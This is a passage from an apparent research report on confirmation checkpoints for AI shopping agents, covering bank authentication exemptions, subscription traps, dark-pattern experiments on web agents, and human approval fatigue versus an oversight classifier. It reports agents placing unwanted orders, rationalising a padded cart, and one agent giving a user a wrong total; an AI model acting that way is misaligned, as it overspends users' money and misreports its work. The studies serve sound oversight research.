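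A bank check of this kind solves several problems from earlier sections. If the user approves €40 for a kettle, the approval won't work for an order of €52 with a warranty. The amount also comes from the payment itself, so an agent that misreads the screen can't change it. Operator told Fowler that his eggs had cost $19.68, but the bank check would have shown $31.43. The payee's name might also expose a fake shop. However, the bank doesn't know what is in the cart, so it can't warn the user about a lamp in the wrong color or 72 unwanted eggs.

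A purchase can still go through without a challenge in several ways:

| Route | Conditions in the EU | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low value | Up to €30, with a limit on the total or the number of payments since the last check | A €28 grocery order |
| Low risk | Up to €100, €250 or €500, depending on the payment provider's fraud rate, and nothing unusual about the payment | A €90 pair of shoes |
| Trusted seller | Any amount, if the customer has put the seller on a list held by the bank | A €600 laptop from a regular shop |
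| Charge started by the merchant | The customer has already authorized such charges | An automatic phone top-up |

The low-value exemption covers much of what people would ask an agent to buy. A bank can limit earlier unchecked payments either to €100 in total or to five in a row. Under the five-payment limit, an agent could place five €30 orders, worth €150, before the bank had to authenticate the customer. The UK financial regulator's *Exemptions from strong customer authentication* (FCA, 2021) gives the same exemption, with limits of £25 per payment and £85 in total.

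For the low-risk exemption, a provider's fraud rate on card payments must be at most 0.13% for purchases up to €100, 0.06% up to €250 and 0.01% up to €500. The provider must also find no warning signs, such as unusual spending, an unfamiliar device or an odd location. These tests are meant to catch thieves. An agent working on the user's own laptop has the right device and location and often visits the user's regular shops, so its orders probably look normal. An agent that runs on a developer's computers, as OpenAI's cloud browser does, may look more suspicious. Its user may then be asked to authenticate more often, which would give them more protection.

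Trusted-seller lists matter less in practice. They can cover payments above €500, according to *Exemptions from strong authentication*, a guide from the French bank La Banque Postale. But few banks, if any, support them, according to Primer's merchant guide, *A complete guide to SCA exemptions*. Primer advises most merchants to focus on the low-value and low-risk exemptions. Shops therefore have a reason to avoid strong authentication, the one check that might catch an agent's missed confirmation.

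Charges started by the merchant are outside the requirement altogether. The Commission explains the rule in the European Banking Authority's *Applicability of SCA to ‘card payments initiated by the payee only’*, in an answer that isn't legally binding. The customer must pass strong authentication when they authorize the charges online, but not for each charge after that. This doesn't cover an ordinary order with a saved card, because the customer's own action triggers the payment. It does cover arrangements such as a prepaid phone account that tops itself up when the balance runs low. (The next section deals with recurring charges.)

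It is hard to tell how often the bank would step in. PwC Legal reports that strong authentication covered 64% of European card payments by value in 2024 but only 40% by number. Contactless payments in physical shops account for much of that gap, so neither figure is the rate for online orders. The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) found less fraud in card payments that had passed strong authentication. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require the check and sellers often don't use it. This is decent evidence that the check stops thieves, though sellers abroad differ in other ways too. It is only indirect evidence about agents, since an agent that skips a confirmation is using its own user's card. The United States has no equivalent legal requirement.

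### One password, many purchases

Amazon patented one-click ordering in September 1999. *Method and system for placing a purchase order via a communications network* (Bezos, Hartman and colleagues, 1999) describes a shop that stores the customer's details and places an order in response to "only a single action". When Barnes & Noble offered something similar, Amazon sued, and a judge ordered Barnes & Noble to stop while the case continued. Barnes & Noble got around the patent by adding a confirmation checkpoint that required shoppers to click a second time. The US patent expired in 2017, and similar checkouts have since spread to many other shops.

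The dispute was about who could remove the extra click. Whether removing it was fair to customers became a legal question later, when children began buying things inside mobile games. In January 2014 Apple settled a case with the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, and agreed to refund at least $32.5 million. According to the complaint, when a parent typed a password, it approved one purchase and let a child make unlimited further purchases for 15 minutes. Apple hadn't told parents about the 15-minute window, and it often didn't explain that the password would complete a purchase. One customer reported that her daughter had spent $2,600 in the game "Tap Pet Hotel".

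The FTC (2014) alleged that when Google introduced in-app charges in 2011, it required no password, so children could spend money by clicking on pop-ups. The following year Google added a password box, but the box didn't show any information about the charge, and entering the password allowed more purchases for 30 minutes without entering it again. Google agreed to pay at least $19 million in refunds to settle the case.

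An agent in a logged-in account is much like those children, because once the account holder has proved who they are, it can spend their money without another check. The comparison is imperfect, since an agent's user has usually asked for something, whereas the parents had often asked for nothing. Apple and Google also settled, so no court ruled on the claims against them. But agent developers can still learn from Google's password box, which added a prompt without showing parents what they were paying for.

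In eWeek's *Apple to Pay $32.5M for Kids' In-App Shopping Sprees*, two FTC commissioners explain that Apple's fault was failing to disclose its 15-minute purchase window. By the same reasoning, it could be fine for a user to let an agent buy groceries for an hour without asking, provided the user knows they have agreed to this.

### Does express checkout meet the accessibility guideline?

Web designers already have a standard for preventing costly mistakes at checkout. The W3C, the organization that develops web standards, includes it in its accessibility guidelines. A page that completes a financial transaction must do at least one of three things:

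- let the user reverse the submission;
- check what the user entered for errors and let them correct it;
- let the user review, correct and confirm the information before it becomes final.

The W3C wrote this guideline mainly for people with disabilities, who may be more likely to press the wrong key or swap two digits. One of its examples is buying a non-refundable airline ticket for the wrong day. Agents make similar mistakes, so the guideline is a reasonable test for the checkouts they use.

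Most express checkouts pass. Amazon's pop-up and Shop Pay's review page both let customers correct an order before it becomes final. A one-click e-book purchase has no such screen, and the shop has nothing to check because the customer didn't enter anything. On a strict reading, it can therefore pass only if the customer can cancel the order or return the book.

Passing the test protects the user less when an agent is shopping, because the guideline depends on a person looking at the screen. If the agent presses "Buy Now" and then the order button in the pop-up, the shop has offered a proper review, but the user sees it only if the agent passes it on.

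### Can't the user just cancel?

For some express checkout purchases, a missed confirmation does little harm because the user can cancel the order or get a refund. If a user can return the wrong $10 e-book in a minute, asking them to confirm every e-book an agent buys is probably a waste of time.

Legal rights to cancel are often generous but have large gaps. EU law gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but it excludes food that spoils quickly, made-to-order goods and hotel stays booked for particular dates. The customer may also have to pay the return postage. In the United States, for flights at least a week away, airlines must either hold a fare for 24 hours or let the customer cancel within that time for a full refund. Same-day grocery deliveries and tickets for tonight's concert, which are natural things to ask an agent to buy, are much harder to undo.

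EU payment law gives customers eight weeks to reclaim some authorized card payments, according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority. This applies only if the customer didn't authorize an exact amount and the charge was higher than they could reasonably have expected. A kettle order with a fixed total of €52 doesn't qualify, even if the agent never mentioned the warranty.

Refunds also help only people who notice the charge. In its own in-app purchase case, Amazon argued that customers hadn't been injured because it gave refunds liberally. The court disagreed in 2016, according to the FTC. It said it was reasonable to conclude that many customers never knew they had bought anything, and it counted time spent seeking refunds as a further injury. It also rejected the idea that asking for consent was incompatible with a smooth checkout.

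The rule from earlier in this report, which compares the average loss from going ahead with the cost of asking, makes it possible to put rough numbers on the reply. Suppose again that one purchase in 20 is unwanted, a prompt costs the user $0.25 and their time is worth $30 an hour. For an order the size of Fowler's, the result depends on how easily the user can undo it:

| What happens after an unwanted $31.43 order | Loss | Average loss per order | Worth asking first? |
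|---|---|---|---|
| The user cancels in one minute | $0.50 | $0.03 | No |
| The user gets a full refund after 20 minutes' work | $10.00 | $0.50 | Yes |
| The same, but the user notices only half the time | $20.72 | $1.04 | Yes |
| The user can't get a refund | $31.43 | $1.57 | Yes |

The prompt is still necessary if a full refund takes 20 minutes to get. Under these assumptions, skipping the prompt makes sense only if undoing the order takes less than 10 minutes and the user will reliably notice the order.

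Short cancellation windows are a particular problem when agents work while the user is away. If a shop allows 30 minutes and the user returns in the evening, the right to cancel has expired. Card alerts for every purchase are a sensible precaution for anyone who lets an agent use a saved card. Fowler learned about his eggs from one.

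## Why are free trials and subscriptions harder to catch?

A negative option is an offer in which the seller treats the customer's silence as consent to be charged. The usual example is a free trial, where the customer pays nothing at first and starts paying a month later unless they cancel. An agent that recognizes ordinary purchases may miss the click that starts a trial because no money changes hands then, but that click is the commit step because it authorizes a future charge.

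### The forms it takes

The offers below are invented, but each follows a common pattern.

| Form | Example | Charge today | Button | Later charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trial | A month of a streaming service | $0 | "Start free trial" | $14.99 a month |
| Introductory price | A newspaper subscription | $1 | "Subscribe" | $17 a month |
| Pre-ticked box | A delivery club added to a kettle order | $40 | "Place order" | $9.99 a month |
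| Membership joined through a checkout button | Free delivery for new members | $40 | "Continue with free delivery" | $14.99 a month |
| Subscribe-and-save | A bag of coffee at 10% off | $18 | "Add to cart" | $18 a month |

An agent that looks for a price finds $0 on the free trial. A request for card details would be a good clue that a charge will follow, since a seller rarely needs a card number for something free, but the agent won't see that request if the account already has a saved card. With the newspaper subscription, the agent may well ask for confirmation, but a prompt that gives the price as $1 leaves out nearly all of the cost.

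A pre-ticked box that starts a free trial membership is harder to catch. The agent recognizes "Place order" and asks the user to approve a $40 kettle, and the shop charges exactly $40. A preselected warranty would have raised the total to $52, but the trial adds nothing at checkout, so the prompt shows the right amount and omits only the membership.

When a button says "Continue with free delivery" and the membership is mentioned only in the small print, an agent trying to keep the price down has a good reason to press it. The agent has the same reason to choose subscribe-and-save, which cuts the price of coffee from $20 to $18. At $18 a month, the subscription costs $216 a year if nobody cancels. The subscribe-and-save option is also on the product page, where a policy like Operator's lets the agent add items to the cart without asking.

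Once the user has subscribed, no checkpoint can stop the later charges, because the seller makes them without any action by the agent. The European bank checks described earlier don't cover them either. An agent that reads the user's email might spot a renewal notice, but by then the user has to cancel the subscription to stop the charges.

### A free month that costs $164.89

Suppose a user tells an agent to ask only about purchases above $50. The agent finds a streaming service that offers a free month followed by $14.99 a month. The first year contains 11 charges, so it costs 11 × $14.99 = $164.89. Whether the agent asks depends on which figure it compares with the limit:

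| Figure | Amount | Above $50? |
|---|---|---|
| Charge today | $0 | No |
| First charge after the trial | $14.99 | No |
| Total after three charges | $44.97 | No |
| Total after four charges | $59.96 | Yes |
| Total for the first year | $164.89 | Yes |

No single charge ever reaches $50, so an agent that checks each payment separately will never ask.

The ask-or-act rule from earlier gives a similar result. If one trial in 20 is unwanted, the average loss is $0 when the agent calculates it from today's price and $8.24 when it uses the cost of the first year. A prompt costs about $0.25 of the user's time, so asking is well worth it. Even if the user notices and cancels after three charges, the average loss is $2.25, which is nine times the cost of the prompt.

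A better confirmation policy would require the agent to ask before it agrees to any future charge, whatever the price today. For this trial, the prompt might read: "The first month is free. The service then charges $14.99 a month until you cancel, starting on January 5. That is $164.89 in the first year." This policy would add a few needless prompts, because an agent may not be able to tell a free account from a free trial when the site already has the user's card.

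### How Amazon enrolled people in Prime

People fail to notice these offers too. Amazon Prime, for example, is a membership that includes free delivery and renews automatically. According to the law firm Willkie (2025), the FTC alleged in its amended complaint of September 2023 that Amazon and its leadership had duped about 35 million people into joining without knowing it, which the complaint called "Nonconsensual Enrollment".

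Amazon offered its Prime membership while people were buying something else. According to *Amazon to pay $2.5 Billion to settle FTC case*, a report by local radio station B99.9, refunds cover people who joined through Amazon's "Single Page Checkout" between June 2019 and June 2025 without realizing it, and people who had trouble canceling. The settlement bans a button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". A shopper could easily think that button was about delivery. An agent that relies on button labels could make the same mistake, and if the user had asked for the cheapest delivery, it would have a reason to avoid the button.

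Amazon settled on September 25, 2025, the second day of a jury trial expected to last 30 days (Alston & Bird, 2025). It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and up to $1.5 billion in refunds, which would be about $43 each for 35 million people. Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but said that it and its executives "have always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion*).

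The case therefore ended without a verdict, and the 35 million is an estimate by the FTC, which brought the case. The FTC says the figure covers people affected by unwanted enrollment or delayed cancellation, so the number who joined without noticing may be smaller. Even a tenth of it would be 3.5 million people, most of whom were looking at the page themselves.

Under the settlement, Amazon must give customers a clear button for declining Prime. During signup, it must also tell them the cost, the date and frequency of charges, whether the membership renews automatically, and how to cancel. An agent needs the same facts to write a good confirmation prompt. Amazon is the only seller bound by these terms, but a federal law sets similar requirements for all sellers.

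### What US law requires

The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA) applies to negative options sold online. The seller must clearly disclose all the important terms before obtaining the customer's billing information, get the customer's express informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

A customer signs up for a subscription once, and the seller then treats every month without a cancellation as agreement to pay again. Amazon argued that ROSCA didn't apply to Prime because customers actively joined by clicking a button, but that doesn't account for the renewals. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) reports that the court denied Amazon's motion on September 17, 2025 and granted part of the FTC's.

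In October 2024 the FTC adopted a broader negative option rule, often called the "click-to-cancel" rule, which would have required sellers to make canceling at least as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of its costs and alternatives. The decision left ROSCA in force, and the FTC settled with Amazon two months later.

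ROSCA gives an agent only limited protection. The Amazon settlement was just the third ROSCA case in which the FTC obtained a civil penalty, according to Willkie, so an agent can't assume that every site follows the law. Disclosures that are clear to a person may also be outside the part of the page that an agent's screenshot shows. (Whether an agent's click counts as the customer's consent is a question for a later section.)

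### Experiments with deceptive design

In 2025, four research groups tested web agents on deceptive design, meaning page layouts or wording that steer people into choices they did not intend. None of the groups published a separate percentage for subscriptions.

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, built 700 tasks, 600 on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. Each task contained an avoidable trick, such as preselected premium shipping on a bouquet. The researchers tested six combinations of model and browser software, with ten attempts at each task. The tricks worked on agents 60% to 79% of the time on the generated sites and 55% to 71% on the real ones, compared with 31% and 33% for people. When the researchers removed the tricks from the generated sites, the agents completed almost every task and never ended up with the unwanted result, so the tricks caused the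 failures.

For *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) inserted tricks into 55 live websites and tested five agents on 313 tasks and 29 people on samples of those tasks. The people avoided 67.5% of the tricks and the agents avoided 62% to 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 29 people, 25 thought the insertions were part of the sites.

Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*, came closest to testing a subscription. On one of their four imitation websites, a pop-up offers a free trial that will later charge the card on file. Pressing "Continue" accepts the trial, while the button to decline, "I don't want benefits", appears only after clicking "More options". They tested six agents on this and 13 other tricks. When only one trick was present at a time, the agents fell for the tricks 41% of the time on average.

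Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six agents and 22 people on 16 dark patterns in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, and also had the people supervise an agent.

The results that bear most directly on subscriptions are:

| Test | Agents that fell for it | People who fell for it |
|---|---|---|
| Free-trial pop-up with a hidden decline button (Ersoy and colleagues) | Three of six agents, at least sometimes | Not tested |
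| Hidden subscriptions, hidden fees and added items (Cuvin and colleagues) | 50–86% | 55% |
| Preselected options, such as a $99.99 annual plan (Guo and colleagues) | 63–87% | 56% |
| Information behind a link, such as an extra fee (Guo and colleagues) | 85–92% | 82% |
| Offers with a prominent accept button, such as a $0 first month (Guo and colleagues) | 0–5% | 0% |
| Preselected checkbox for sharing information (Tang and colleagues) | Four of six agents; the other two asked the user | 67% |

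Agents were very good at turning down an extra when they could see both the offer and a way to decline it. Both agents and people did badly when they had to untick a box or open a link. This suggests that a clear decline button, like the one Amazon now has to provide, would help agents a lot.

The figures for information behind a link probably overstate the problem. Guo and colleagues counted a failure whenever the agent or person didn't open the link, but some people may have left it unopened because they didn't care about the fee.

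The three agents that never accepted the free trial also never finished the shopping task. This was typical of the weaker agents. Ersoy and colleagues reviewed 50 recordings in which such agents failed a task but avoided the trick, and found that most had got stuck or given up before the trick could work. The two most capable agents overall fell for tricks most often, at rates of 69% and 72%.

Some agents noticed the trick and went ahead. In one of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks, an agent buying a headset stand found an extra "Packaging" item in the cart and a higher total than it expected. It attributed the higher total to quality materials and continued to the checkout. A free trial wouldn't have raised the total, so the agent would have had one less sign that something was wrong.

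The studies reached different results on whether people do better than agents, which may be because their tasks differed. Agents fell for claims about a product's popularity 60% to 94% of the time in Cuvin and colleagues' study, but only 6% to 7% of the time in Guo and colleagues' study. In Guo and colleagues' study, the claim could be promoting an unrequested protection plan, which the agent could refuse. An agent choosing between two air fryers has no such reason to reject the one a site promotes. Subscriptions are usually unrequested extras, so Guo and colleagues' study is probably the better guide to offers that the agent can see.

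### Would a better model help?

The evidence is mixed. In one family of open models, Cuvin and colleagues found that tricks worked about 40% of the time on the smallest model and 74% of the time on the largest. Some of that increase probably came from greater competence, since the largest model also completed three times as many tasks and so had more chances to reach the trick.

More reasoning didn't help either. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell for about 38% of the tricks with a small reasoning budget and 71% with a large one. With the small budget, it dismissed a pop-up for an air fryer as "classic marketing". With the large one, it closed the pop-up but later treated it as a sign that the air fryer was worthwhile, and chose that product. GPT-5 did somewhat better than the older GPT-4o in the same software, falling for 71% of the tricks against 79%. Newer agents may have improved further, but their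 scores on ordinary tasks aren't good evidence that they have.

### Which defenses helped?

Cuvin and colleagues gave four agents a description of common tricks, including hidden subscriptions, and the tricks' average success rate fell from 75% to 63%. When they instead warned the agents about the particular kind of trick on the page, the rate fell to 46%.

The second defense simulates a separate model that checks each page, but the researchers assumed that this model would always identify the trick. In a separate test, models identified it at least once in only 63% to 73% of tasks. If agents received a warning in 70% of tasks and had no protection in the rest, the tricks would still work about 55% of the time. Both defenses helped most against false urgency and claims of popularity. They helped less when the agent had to take several steps to avoid the trick, such as when a free trial's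 decline button is hidden behind another menu.

Telling the agent exactly what to do also had limited success. Ersoy and colleagues tried instructions as specific as choosing "more options" and then "I don't want benefits". The test also included tricks involving an added warranty and an advertisement. Across all the tricks, agents with specific instructions were still fooled 43% of the time. A real user couldn't write such instructions without having seen the pop-up.

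Asking the user was more promising. Operator and Claude's computer-use agent both paused to ask in four of Tang and colleagues' 16 tests, including the one with the preselected checkbox. The other four agents, which used general-purpose models in separate browser software, mostly went ahead without asking. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to safety policies that cover sensitive actions such as financial transactions and subscription confirmations.

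*SusBench* gave agents no credit for asking for confirmation. OpenAI's agent often did, but an automated script answered "yes" to every request. The results therefore apply to agents whose users approve everything. A user who read the requests might have stopped some of the unwanted choices, if the agent had mentioned them.

Supervising an agent helped people avoid some tricks much more than others. Tang and colleagues showed participants recordings of Operator at work and let them object. The share who avoided a preselected checkbox rose from 33% when they worked alone to 80% when they supervised. When the site disguised information or made it look irrelevant, the share rose only from 20% to 33%. Only about a dozen people faced each trick in each condition, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that a supervisor is a weak defense when the renewal terms are in the small print.

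### Signing up and getting out

Agents can also resist these offers in ordinary use. Operator declined Instacart's membership and, once asked for the full cost, found Comcast's later price increase. In The Washington Post, Fowler suggested that agents could help against hidden privacy settings and misleading search results. That seems reasonable for offers agents can see, since *SusBench*'s agents rarely accepted them.

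No well-documented case involves an agent signing its user up for an unwanted subscription. This is weak reassurance, because recurring charges easily go unreported.

Letting an agent join a free trial on the assumption that it can cancel later is risky. Obstruction, which includes subscriptions that are easy to join but hard to leave, was the most effective kind of trick in *DECEPTICON*. It worked on agents 86% to 100% of the time, compared with 44% for people. Obstruction also includes obstacles to comparing prices, so the rate for cancellations alone could be lower. If a user wants the trial, the agent should find out how to cancel before it signs up. If the service lets customers keep the free month after canceling, the agent can cancel right away, while the user is still there to check that the cancellation went through.

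## Why do people approve purchases without checking them?

People often approve purchases without checking them because nearly every earlier prompt was harmless. The more often they see a prompt, the less they respond to it, which is called habituation. They also check less when the agent is usually right, and a rare mistake is easy to miss among many correct orders. Matt Smith may have missed an order for 72 eggs for any of these reasons. But some people read a prompt and agree anyway, and some prompts leave out the fact that would have made the user refuse.

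### How quickly habituation sets in

Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, recruited 600 people online to sort pictures of Batman into photographs and cartoons. After each picture, a small notice showed their score, and they had to press "Continue" to dismiss it. Most of them got an imitation Firefox security message in place of one of these notices, either after the first picture, before they had seen any score notices, or after 14 notices.

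The researchers published their results as odds, which convert to these percentages:

| Message | Similarity to the score notice | Accepted at the start | Accepted after 14 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share your location | Very close | 25% | 46% |
| Install an add-on | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Open a spreadsheet containing macros | Slight | 13% | 8% |
| Save a program | Slight | 3% | 3% |

Participants hadn't seen these messages earlier in the experiment, so the score notices must have dulled their response. The effect appeared only for messages that looked like the notices, and it was barely statistically significant for the add-on message. To check that people weren't just tired, the researchers showed some of them a picture of a yellow duck instead, which they took about as long to dismiss after 14 notices as at the start.

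Under Google's sample policy, a user might have to answer four other prompts before the one about the purchase. If all five look the same, the user learns from the first four to dismiss the fifth. Vance and colleagues report that earlier work, including brain imaging by members of their team, found that the brain responds less to security warnings over time.

People also bring habits from other software. For *Trained to accept?* (2010), Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that stressed a free choice made people less likely to consent. The researchers concluded that years of license agreements had taught people to accept familiar-looking dialogs blindly. Similarly, Felt and colleagues found that few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens Android once showed before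 installing an app, according to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a paper on approval prompts for agents.

### Warnings that people obey

Some warnings still work despite habituation. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. People continued past only 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, depending on the browser and the threat. When the browser couldn't verify a site's identity, they continued past 33% of the warnings in Firefox and 70% in Chrome.

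The gap between the two kinds of warning probably arose because the malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, while an honest but badly configured site could trigger an identity warning. Chrome also repeated the identity warning on every visit, whereas Firefox could remember that the user had accepted it. Akhawe and Felt suspected that the extra warnings made Chrome's users less attentive, but couldn't confirm it. An agent's purchase prompt is more like an identity warning than a malware warning, because the user is usually right to continue.

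Many people who clicked through browser warnings can't have read much of them. In Chrome, 47% of those who clicked through an identity warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left the site took up to 3.5 seconds. People opened Chrome's longer explanation at only 1.6% of warnings, and nobody opened Firefox's technical details. If an agent puts the delivery charge behind a "See details" link, almost nobody is likely to see it.

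An extra click doesn't seem to help. Chrome required two clicks to get past a malware warning and Firefox required one, but Chrome users bypassed the warning at least as often. People would probably also dismiss an "Are you sure?" prompt shown after the purchase prompt.

### When the agent is usually right

People tend to check a machine less carefully because it normally works, which is called automation complacency. The closest evidence for browser agents comes from a study by Tang and colleagues in which people watched recordings of Operator, and letting a recording play counted as approval.

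Several participants looked only at the product Operator had chosen. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags and later realized they might be too small. Participants said they had noticed nothing manipulative on the page 66% of the time after supervising the agent and 59% of the time after working alone. That difference is small for a study with so few participants, but it fits their accounts.

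Supervision still did more good than harm. People avoided ten of the 16 tricks more often when supervising than when working alone, and two of them less often. When a site slipped an extra item into the cart, 70% of people avoided buying it when working alone and 100% did when supervising. Someone watching an agent click can spot an extra item much more easily than a better product on a page the agent never opened.

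Checking less can also be a sensible use of time. If reading a purchase prompt properly takes ten seconds, that time is worth about $0.08 at $30 an hour. For an order of $31.43, reading is worth the time only if more than about one order in 380 is wrong, assuming that the reader catches the error and would otherwise lose the full price.

| Orders with an error | Average loss without reading | Cost of reading | Worth reading? |
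|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $1.57 | $0.08 | Yes |
| 1 in 200 | $0.16 | $0.08 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.03 | $0.08 | No |

Participants interviewed by Zhou and colleagues seemed to reason this way, because they were content with fewer confirmations when the agent was accurate. As agents improve, more users will reasonably stop reading confirmations, and they will miss the few errors that remain. Even if an agent gets only one purchase in 1,000 wrong, a $2,000 flight is worth ten seconds of checking, but users in the habit of approving groceries without checking may approve the flight the same way.

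### What does a high approval rate show?

The number of requests that people approve is a poor measure of how carefully they check. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten of them are bad. Four reviewers might produce these results:

| Reviewer | Requests approved | Bad requests stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Catches every bad request and approves the rest | 99% | 10 of 10 |
| Catches one bad request in ten and approves the rest | 99.9% | 1 of 10 |
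| Never reads anything and always approves | 100% | 0 of 10 |
| Never reads anything and rejects 3% at random | 97% | 0.3 of 10, on average |

A high approval rate could mean that people aren't reading the requests, or that the agent rarely asks for anything bad. The approval rates of the perfect reviewer and the worst one differ by one percentage point, and the reviewer who rejects at random has the lowest rate.

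The most widely quoted figure about approving agents' actions comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click reflexively, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Careful users would also approve 97% of prompts if only 3% deserved rejection.

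Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they do object to some dialogs. But a plan gives people more to object to than a command to run a routine test does. Users' decisions to turn off prompts are better evidence of fatigue. Among users, 62% have at some point used a mode that skips prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off.

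Approval histories can also mislead software that learns from them. As *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep moving, so it isn't good evidence of growing trust. If a user approves 20 grocery orders in two seconds each, a shopping agent that learned from those answers might stop asking about groceries, even though the user may have approved them out of boredom.

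### People against a classifier

Planting an error and seeing whether people catch it is a much better test. Anthropic commissioned one with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

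The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's reviewing classifier, a model that checks each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. The rest of the table follows from those numbers:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
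|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the classifier and the person to approve each command would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%. People caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, which suggests that they mostly noticed the obvious ones and that their careless checking added very little to a good classifier.

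People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have become habituated to the prompts, or they may have missed the dangerous command because rare errors are hard to spot, since someone who has just seen 50 harmless commands has little reason to expect a dangerous one. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Some of the drop may also have occurred because people who approve quickly could reach their fiftieth prompt sooner and so make up more of the later group. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to show each tester the dangerous command.

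Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fatigue during the session can't be the main problem. They may have already had a habit of approving commands, or not understood what the commands would do.

The comparison warrants caution, partly because Anthropic makes the classifier and published the results when it made the classifier the default. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this test, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In an earlier test on Anthropic employees' work, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, which probably matters. In a 2007 experiment described by Akhawe and Felt, 53% of all participants clicked through a warning on a bank's site, compared with 36% of those using their own accounts.

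Evidence from actual use supports the test result but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

I accept that people are bad at reviewing a long series of coding commands, and that a classifier did far better in this test. But I wouldn't apply the 13.6% figure to purchases, because most people can tell whether they want 72 eggs, while even a programmer may not know what a long command will delete.

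### Have researchers tested purchase prompts?

A few studies have tested purchase prompts, but only in simulations or with recordings. In Yan's simulated day, three groups got prompts about the unrequested travel insurance and lounge pass. One group approved or refused each of the agent's 18 actions. A second group reviewed the ten actions that a model passed on after screening all 18. The third group set standing rules first and got a prompt when a rule required it.

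| Group | Prompts per person | Approved the insurance | Approved the lounge pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided everything | 18 | 12 of 34 (35%) | 11 of 34 (32%) |
| A model screened the actions | 10 | 22 of 44 (50%) | 17 of 44 (39%) |
| Set standing rules first | 10.9 on average | 19 of 31 (61%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |

The people who made every decision themselves seem to have read the prompts. They spent about eight seconds on each decision and allowed 94% of the actions the task required but only 40% of the unrequested ones. Eighteen prompts may have been too few to tire them.

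The group with standing rules approved unrequested purchases most often, even though it got fewer prompts than the first group. Only people who had chosen "ask" for spending got these prompts, but that can't explain the whole difference, because the approval rate would still have been 54% if the four who hadn't chosen it had all refused the lounge pass. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, and Yan couldn't determine why the group approved more. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so asking users whether they feel in control is a poor way to test a checkpoint.

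In Tang and colleagues' study, participants almost always checked what the agent was doing when it explicitly asked for approval, such as before placing an order. But they knew researchers were watching, and each supervised only eight tasks.

Neither study used participants' own money, planted a wrong total or followed anyone through months of repeat orders. A developer could run that test fairly easily. About once in every 50 purchases, the prompt could include an item the user hadn't asked for. If the user approved it, the software could remove the extra item before placing the order. The share of planted items that users caught would measure attention directly. Users would have to agree to this in advance, since many would dislike being shown false orders. The test might also keep them alert, because errors would no longer be so rare.

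### Errors that a careful reader can't catch

A purchase prompt prevents an unwanted order only if the agent asks, the prompt reveals the problem and the user notices it. For a given kind of error, the share that the checkpoint stops is roughly

*a* × *s* × *n*

Here *a* is the chance that the agent asks, *s* is the chance that the prompt shows the error when it does, and *n* is the chance that the user notices an error that is on display. With invented figures, the effect of improving each part looks like this:

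| Change | Agent asks | Prompt shows the error | User notices | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 98% | 60% | 50% | 29% |
| The agent always asks | 100% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| The prompt lists every charge and item | 98% | 95% | 50% | 47% |
| The user pays more attention | 98% | 60% | 80% | 47% |
| A fuller prompt and an attentive user | 98% | 95% | 80% | 74% |

If the prompt gives the wrong total, as Operator's report to Fowler did, *s* is zero for that error, and the user won't catch it by reading the prompt more carefully.

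An agent that doesn't notice a changed price is likely to write a confirmation prompt that doesn't mention the change. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on shopping pages altered in several ways. The model consistently avoided deceptive pop-ups and banners but missed a 20% increase in the total price every time. If the agent copied the new total into its prompt, a user who remembered the old one might object. If it repeated the price it had noted earlier, the user would approve a price that the shop wasn't going to charge.

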